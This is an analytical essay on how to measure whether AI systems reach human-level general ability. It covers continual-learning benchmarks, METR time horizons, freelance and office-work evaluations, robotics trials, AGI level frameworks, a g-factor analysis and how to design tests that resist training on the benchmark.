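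Faster computers might not remove the need to keep learning after training. One of Javed and Sutton's reasons, reported in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The paper contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. An agent with this picture could go into a new situation without further training. But while a good general picture of stable things like physics would reduce what a newcomer has to learn, they would still have to learn facts that change over time, such as who approves expenses.

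Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!* by putting the agent inside its environment. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules. The Game of Life can run any computer program, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent. Because the grid is endless, the world is always bigger than the agent, however large the agent grows.

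They then give the agent a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given the past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior. An agent that does the same thing forever scores about zero, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that repeats a random string of 1,000 digits scores about 1,000 digits, because the program has to contain the whole string unless it can copy it from the past.

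K can't be computed in general, so the researchers compare the prediction errors of a predictor that stops learning now with those of one that keeps learning, and score the agent on the difference. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the goal, because stopping makes the two predictors identical and the score zero. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a different goal, such as filing tax returns correctly, for which a frozen model given this year's tax code might be enough. Support for the big world hypothesis still has to come from measuring how fast a fixed model's performance decays in particular jobs.

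### Notes, long prompts and retraining

The competing view is that a model can keep learning without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional work, describes a learner as a pair (θ, s), where θ is the weights and s is everything the harness stores, such as notes and saved procedures. Experience can update either one, but today's agents learn only by changing s.

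Much of what an employee learns in the first months would fit into a long prompt. At 30,000 tokens a day, a prompt of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimated that the maximum length of prompts had been growing 30-fold a year, but warned that very long ones would be slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, predicts that steady improvements in models' notes and long prompts will produce useful continual learning over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. Retraining can supply the public knowledge that changes between releases, and the leading companies now release new models every few months.

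The measured results are less impressive. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, and earns more the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its past experience and calculated

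gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

The best system had a gain of about 25%. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%, because it would have earned 15 of the 60 points it had been missing.

| What the system kept | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole history, in the prompt | 25.4% | 20.1% |
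| History that a coding harness condenses when it gets long | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it goes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Memories that the Mem0 software extracts and looks up | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook that the ACE software revises after each problem | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than software designed to manage memory, though one such program, Mem0, matched it. The margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, so the ranking near the top is not very reliable. How the systems failed is more informative. They kept relying on early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them, and they learned very little in the epidemiology task.

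Notes can also decay. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in agents, describes a study in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the agent did worse than it would have with no notes. Small losses could add up to cause this. If each rewrite preserves any given detail 95% of the time, only about 8% of the details survive 50 rewrites. That would also be a form of forgetting, in text instead of weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) isolates the problem by giving a model the same records either all at once or in a stream of batches and comparing the notes it produces.

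*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to an actual job. It has 120 tasks written by professionals, each with five assignments that build on one another. One task starts with a list of the bug fixes that affect a company's chip and ends with a notice to customers about chips already on sale. Agents keep their notes throughout a task and must pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 48% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, the typical combination passed the first assignment 62.5% of the time and all five 8% of the time.

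The drop from 62.5% to 8% can be explained by the requirement to pass five hard assignments in a row. An agent that learned nothing between assignments and had a 62.5% chance of passing each one would pass all five less than 10% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the agent learned. The grading is also strict, since a submission has to satisfy every item on a list that averages 27 items. If the automatic grader wrongly rejected even 1% of satisfied items, it would fail about a quarter of perfect submissions. The benchmark's designers say that a further experiment that wipes the agent's notes before each task would show how much the notes contribute.

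The harness clearly matters, whatever the reason. With the same six models, agents passed 28% of the assignments using the Hermes-Agent harness and 17% using OpenClaw. Preserving reasoning made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Neither of the other two benchmarks tested Astra or anything newer, and newer models have improved at memory. *When Memories Get Good* reports, for example, that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

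Some startups are trying to make models learn by updating their weights instead. Engram, whose co-founder Jessy Lin was the first author of the 2025 paper on sparse memory updates, describes its models as "always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Trajectory, according to Inc. Russia, collects feedback from customers' applications and uses it to retrain open models automatically. Harvey, one of its customers, uses it to teach models the finer points of analyzing contracts. Trajectory's approach falls somewhere between occasional retraining and continuous learning.

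### What would show that the difference matters

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay a chain of suppliers to build RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that these environments would be a waste of money if a system that learned like a person were close, because it could pick up such skills on the job. The argument has some force, but a company might reasonably want a system that starts with these skills and can also learn on the job, just as employers who expect to train their staff still prefer applicants who know Excel.

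A direct test would give copies of one model and a few newly hired people the same job for six months. One copy would start fresh every morning, a second would keep its full history and notes, and a third would also update its weights. If the second copy improved as quickly as the people and the third did no better than the second, fixed weights would not be an obstacle in that kind of job, and Patel's objection would be much weaker. The objection would stand if the second copy leveled off after a few weeks while the people or the third copy kept improving.

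The result would depend on the job chosen. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferences or the name of a database table. They are probably much worse for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as telling from the sound of a machine that a bearing is about to fail. A fair trial would therefore include work that needs such skills. It would also retest the third copy on everything it could do on its first day, to check whether it had forgotten older skills, such as arithmetic, while learning the job.

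## How they perform on long projects and physical work

A six-month trial alongside new employees would be the best evidence about whether these systems can do a job, but most measurements so far use tasks that take a person between a few seconds and a few days. These tasks are still more relevant to the claim of human-level ability than puzzles are, because most of them are work that somebody would pay for. Scores range from under 20% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in who chose the tasks and who judged the results.

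### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to do a set of software and research tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and stopped them after eight hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. METR then gave the same tasks to 12 language models and fitted a curve of success against length. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and nearly two hours for o3, from 2025, doubling about every seven months.

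The method leaves out people who failed, as ARC Prize also does. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical worker, so the method probably understates the horizon a little.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. On the new set, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of companies' computation. This is close to the turning point Ord expected.

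METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March, puts it at about 12. Its writer had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, so a model released in February had already reached about half that figure.

The same model's 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, was only about one hour. A curve through both points is

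success = 1 / (1 + (t / 14.5)^0.53)

where t is the task's length in hours. It gives 97% for a one-minute task, 58% for an eight-hour one and 22% for a month's work of 160 hours. Success falls slowly with length, so a small change in the data moves the horizon a lot. Suppose the estimate depended on ten eight-hour tasks, with the slope of the curve fixed. Six successes would imply a horizon of 17 hours and seven would imply 40.

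METR has too few tasks to avoid this problem. Most of the original ones took its contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models fail relatively few tasks even in the enlarged set. The human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements, according to the March post. Any estimate of a horizon well beyond eight hours therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

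The obvious remedy, paying people to do longer tasks, is expensive. At tenfold growth a year, 12 hours in February would become about 80 hours in December. If METR paid three people to do each of 50 tasks of that length, the work would take 12,000 hours, or about six years full-time for one person. By the time they finished, newer models would be able to do longer tasks.

Companies can still show what a model does over longer periods by giving it a single project. Anthropic says that an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the result boots on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers, windows and an installer. This is far more than a person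 could build in eight days. But Anthropic picked the project, in a field with many finished examples online and tests that can show whether each part works. One project doesn't give a success rate, and this one gives no reason to expect the same on an eight-day project in a field like labor law.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

A company that hands its own work to agents can measure how often they finish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely with the kind of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives more of the breakdown:

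| Work handed to agents, August to October 2026 | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

By the usual argument about checkable rewards, models should do better on code than on status reports, because a program can test code far more easily than it can grade a report. One likely reason they do better on reports is that writing a good-enough report is easier than writing code that works inside a large existing system.

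An AI system, rather than a person, judged whether each task had succeeded. For its first *Research acceleration* report, from September, OpenAI rated each task's difficulty by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and dropped cases where the outcome was uncertain. The November report uses an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. If researchers had learned which jobs suit agents, the success rate would have risen even without better agents. But OpenAI also found that they delegated longer and higher-level work over time, which would lower the rate, so the doubling probably reflects better agents.

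These rates are lower than the time horizons would suggest. The curve above gives Opus 4.6 about a 70% chance on a three-hour task, yet eight months later OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the real three-hour tasks. METR's tasks contain everything the solver needs, while a research task often depends on knowing why a colleague set up an experiment in an odd way, or which result would change the plan. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to fix. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

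Agents can still be worth having if they are unreliable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The median researcher said they would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

### Freelance projects and office work

Most jobs are outside software, and the Remote Labor Index is the most carefully judged test of that work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans, jewelry models and audio editing. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. People compare each AI submission with the work the client paid for, and a model gets credit only if its version is at least as good.

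When the index came out, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later Claude Fable 5 passed about 38, or 15.8%. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others, mainly because its tokens cost more. People had been paid an average of $600 per project, so cost is not what keeps clients from using agents for the projects they fail.

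This index is also evidence against extending time horizons beyond software, because the time a person needs is a useful measure of difficulty for programming but a poor one for freelance work in general. Success did not fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that takes people hours, but they failed at quick jobs like transcribing a piece of music.

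The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. Its threshold was set to match people's verdicts on older models. It ranked newer models correctly but was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting it, which is the kind of computer work that agents do badly. A judge with these faults would also make a poor grader for RL.

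*GDPval*, a broader set of tests from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experts based on work they had done. OpenAI has since built a harder version with projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on the harder version. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models, so the scores don't show whether Astra leads. It did compare Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with many steps, and Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a measure that gives partial credit. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

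In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy. Their test leaves out fields such as government and real estate, and its 206 tasks cover 11 areas where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for an investor, but a test of whether one system can match people across domains should include the omitted fields, because developers have had less reason to train for them.

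Even a broad set of tasks can miss most of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test, and concluded that rising scores should go along with real usefulness. But they found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelancer's brief already states what the client wants, and working that out can be the hardest part of the job.

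Epoch AI has tried to get around this by giving models its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on these tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's Capabilities Index. One research group is a tiny sample of employers, but the result is evidence against the view that a high score across 41 benchmarks amounts to human-level ability at a desk job.

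Agents also struggle with everyday tasks. ShellBench tests them three times on each task in a simulated life that includes emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time.

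### A factory and a simulated kitchen

Robots have one very high score on physical work and many low ones. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a pilot on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robots corrected some of their own mistakes.

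Whether 96% is good enough depends on what is being counted. If it is the rate for a single bracket and a tray holds 20, only 44% of trays would be free of mistakes before any correction. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs.

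The Mercedes robots had a few weeks of extra training for their task, so that result is an example of choosing accuracy. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's tests of the previous version, from July, which better show the range of results. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It succeeded with a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and with a dustpan in 32%. DeepMind says version 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often, depending on the task. A 36% success rate would then rise to between 47% and 72%, which is a large gain in four months but still too unreliable for cleaning work.

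General language models can also direct robots, though nobody designed them for it. In November, Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. The model got five practice runs per task, could save notes, and was then tested with changed rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded in every episode of four tasks (crossing a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor) and in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six.

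The main problem was using the robot's hands. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they did move a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although the instructions described it as fragile.

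Progress here has still been quick. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra led it briefly after the model's September release, ahead of models built specially for robots, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% to Astra's 29.8%. Anthropic says Fable can do robot tasks it never trained on. This is evidence of transfer from text and code to movement. But the choice of tasks somewhat favors language models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks like arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. Astra would have lost its lead if RoboDojo had included a few more tasks that require precision.

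Speed is another limit, as it was for V-JEPA 2. Astra stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and it is too large to run on the robot itself. Better software helps. In an experiment on real robot arms that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164 each. When the experimenters let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell to 4 minutes and the average cost to $13.

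### Why physical skill comes slowly

Language models learn first from text, and people have written very little about physical skills such as how hard to squeeze an egg. Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned partly from 5,000 hours of recorded touch, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which would take over two billion hours to read at 20,000 tokens an hour. That is more than 400,000 times as many hours. An hour of touch data may contain more useful detail than an hour of reading, but hardly enough to make up that difference.

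Robot trials are also slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a robot's success rate from 96% to 98%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a team needs about 1,100 attempts with each version. At four minutes an attempt, one robot would take three days per version, and somebody would have to put the bottles back each time. A software team can run the same number of tests in parallel in a few hours. RL needs far more trials than this, and a robot that explores at random can break itself or the furniture.

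Simulation is the usual solution, and it has improved. Gemini 4 Argon builds a detailed copy of a scene from camera recordings, then generates thousands of practice trials in it. But a simulation is useful only where it matches the world, and robot companies keep finding places where theirs don't. Fetch Robotics tested warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, which badly hurt its algorithms. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every floor until it met an unusually grippy carpet that nobody would have thought to simulate. The staff responded by buying many carpets.

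### Should physical tasks count?

Several definitions of AGI exclude physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick considers only intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Mollick concedes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even with this restriction, he calls Fable 5.2 only "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

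A test of human-level ability across domains should include physical work, though there is a decent argument for leaving it out. A person who is paralyzed has general intelligence, and a model may fail because the robot it controls is clumsy. But the claim covers nearly all kinds of task, and physical work such as cooking, nursing and plumbing is a large share of what people do. Leaving it out would also remove the hardest test of the claim, because data on physical work are scarce and trials are slow.

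Researchers could test whether a robot's failures come from its model or its hardware by having a person operate the same robot by remote control, with the same cameras and delays, and comparing the results. If the person couldn't get the laundry into the machine either, the three-fingered hand would be the cause. If the person managed it after half an hour's practice, the model would be missing an ability that people have, and better hardware would not fix that.

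## How to tell general ability from many narrow successes

A robot might fold towels well because it learned from recordings of people folding ten thousand towels, or because it can handle any soft object. Testing it on towels can't distinguish these explanations, but testing it on a tent might. The same problem applies to AI systems in general. Whenever a model passes a new test, it may have abilities that carry over to tasks nobody prepared it for, or it may have many separate skills, each learned from its own data.

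All four views of deep learning are consistent with continued gains on published tests, so those gains don't favor any of them. The views differ in what they predict for tasks that developers never prepared for. If scale and refinements are enough, models should improve at such tasks without anyone working on each one. If Sutskever is right, ability should stay concentrated around whatever companies train on. Silver and Sutton would expect an agent to master anything it can practice, whether or not people have written about it. Marcus would expect a system without explicit rules to fail when a problem is changed in ways that shouldn't matter.

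### Levels and profiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed rating AI systems on two scales. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and breadth is the range of tasks it does that well. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, gave these examples:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
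|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

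Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems in separate columns, which distinguishes AlphaZero from a chatbot that is mediocre at thousands of things. They rate systems only by what they can do, not how they do it, so a patchwork of narrow skills that passed enough tasks would count as general.

It is harder to say how many tasks a system must pass to count as general. A general system at the Competent level must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues guess that the required share will be very high but below 100%. They also write that anyone can show a system hasn't reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These two rules conflict for the kind of system people are most likely to argue about, one that passes 97% of tasks but fails a few ordinary ones.

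DeepMind's newer proposal replaces the single level with a profile of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would test each faculty with secret tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. For specialist skills such as contract law, this standard is much easier to meet than the 2023 levels, which would compare the system with lawyers.

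Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems because they think existing benchmarks are inadequate for profiling real ones. Good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and many of the good tests that exist are public.

Hendrycks and colleagues have scored real systems, but only two old ones. Each ability is worth ten points:

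| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published table. GPT-5's total is probably a poor guide to the best current models. It scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since shown a very similar ability in ARC's games.

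A total score also depends on how its components are weighted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect cognitive abilities and no body would score 50% on that scale but 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose one system has an 80% chance of completing any given task in ten domains, while another always succeeds in eight of them and always fails in the other two. Both average 80%, but the first system can try again when it fails, and it will succeed within two independent attempts 96% of the time. The second will keep failing in its two bad domains however often it tries.

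The gap widens when a job needs several abilities at once. If a job draws on five of the ten domains, the first system completes it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The second completes it only when all five are among its good ones, which happens for 22% of such jobs. For jobs that draw on eight domains, the figures are 17% and 2%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the same criticism of the average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and proposes a family of stricter scores,

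score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and when p is hugely negative only the lowest score matters. The table adds a third system, which scores 10 instead of 0 in its two bad domains.

| Rule | 80 in all ten | 100 in eight, 0 in two | 100 in eight, 10 in two |
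|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 80 | 0 | 63 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 80 | 0 | 36 |
| Weakest domain | 80 | 0 | 10 |

Fourati's final score averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5 from 58 (the total in the version of the table he used) to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. The scores should fall, but how far they fall depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. That gives a geometric mean of 16, while using one hundredth would give about 39.

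The strictest approach is to judge a system by its weakest domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by the worst result on any of its tests, and grants a level only if every family passes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this approach informally by comparing a mind to an engine, which is limited by its worst part. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent, even if it earns nine points for speed.

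The engine comparison works only if one ability can't substitute for another, and some partly can. Models use long prompts in place of long-term memory and web searches in place of accurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh, since people with poor memories keep diaries and do their jobs well. It is fairer to let the system use its notes on the memory test and see what it still can't do.

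Judging a system by its weakest domain has other problems. A deaf person would score zero for hearing, but that wouldn't show a lack of general intelligence. Measurement error also biases the lowest of ten scores downward. If a system's true score is 80 everywhere and each test has a typical error of 5 points, its lowest result will be about 72 on average. Splitting the domains more finely can also lower the weakest score. The full set of scores, with margins of error, is therefore more useful than any single number calculated from it.

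### Does one factor explain the scores?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor behind the pattern. Statisticians look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. With k tests, each correlated with every other at r, this sum accounts for a share

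(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five perfectly correlated ones give 100%. For people, a single factor usually accounts for 40–60%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models. His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of this reflects progress, because a 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71, which by the formula gives 77%. He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor accounted for 66%.

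The models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do, but this is only limited evidence of general ability, because training separately for each test could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten companies train this way, and nothing learned for one test helps with another. The company with the most money buys the most practice on every test and comes first on all of them, while the poorest comes last. The scores would be almost perfectly correlated. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence.

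The method also can't detect a weakness that all models share, because it relies on differences between their scores. If no model could remember yesterday's conversation, all would score zero on a memory test, and adding that test would leave the general factor as strong as before.

Krakauer found that the general factor may be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second factor seemed to separate models that were good at hard reasoning from models that were good at recall. Krakauer takes this as a sign that abilities are diversifying instead of converging on one general intelligence. But the later group had only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some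 of the tests, which lowers the correlations because chance makes up more of the remaining differences.

Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others are better evidence, because they change one thing at a time.

### How much a good score should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should shift belief between the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if general / chance of the result if a patchwork)

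The probabilities here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is general or a patchwork of narrow skills, and the model gets a high score on a test that has been public for a year. A general system would do this with probability 0.9. A patchwork would do it with probability 0.8, because its developers have had a year to train for the test. The odds become 0.9 to 0.8, so belief that the model is general rises from 50% to only 53%.

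Now suppose the model scores high on its first attempt at a test in a domain where it had no training. A general system might do this with probability 0.7 and a patchwork with probability 0.1. Belief that the model is general rises to 88%, even though a general system was less likely to pass this test than the public one. It would take high scores on about 17 public tests to match this one result. Even that assumes the public results are independent, which they are not, because training for benchmarks would explain all of them.

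Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that the developer secretly trained the system on similar tasks, in which case the probabilities for the public test apply. The chance of a high score is then 0.76 for a general system and 0.31 for a patchwork, and a high score raises belief that the system is general to 71% instead of 88%. Knowing what a developer trained on can therefore be as informative as a harder test.

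A failure at first contact is informative too. With the original numbers, it would lower belief from 50% to 25%.

### What a good test needs

A good test of general ability is one that a general system would probably pass and a system with only a collection of narrow skills would probably fail.

Tests of general ability should use new formats as well as new questions. Burnell and colleagues want several formats for each faculty, because quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tests that add new questions every month or generate them while the model is being tested. This prevents memorizing, but the model may still have practiced that kind of question. Testers therefore also have to keep inventing new kinds of tasks, and Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark"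 to which testers can keep adding them.

A test of general ability should be one the model was not specifically trained to pass. Outsiders can write the test after a company has frozen the model's weights, so the model cannot have practiced on it. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent party to check both the tasks and the results. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or asking similar ones, since a model that has memorized a test should do worse on the variations. Each safeguard works only once per task, because a developer that has seen a task can train its next model on it.

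The test should compare how people and machines improve, as well as how they start. Suppose a system scores 60 on its first attempt at an unfamiliar job and 62 after a week, while a new employee goes from 20 to 75. A single test at the start would rank the system far ahead, but the later scores would show that it began with more relevant knowledge and learned almost nothing. The comparison is fair only if people and machines get the same instructions and tools. ARC Prize notes that in one of its experiments Astra could write its own programs, while the human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

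Testers should choose the harness before anyone sees the tasks. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very different under two harnesses. Either harness can give a fair result, but a developer who tries twenty and reports the best score has in effect trained on the test.

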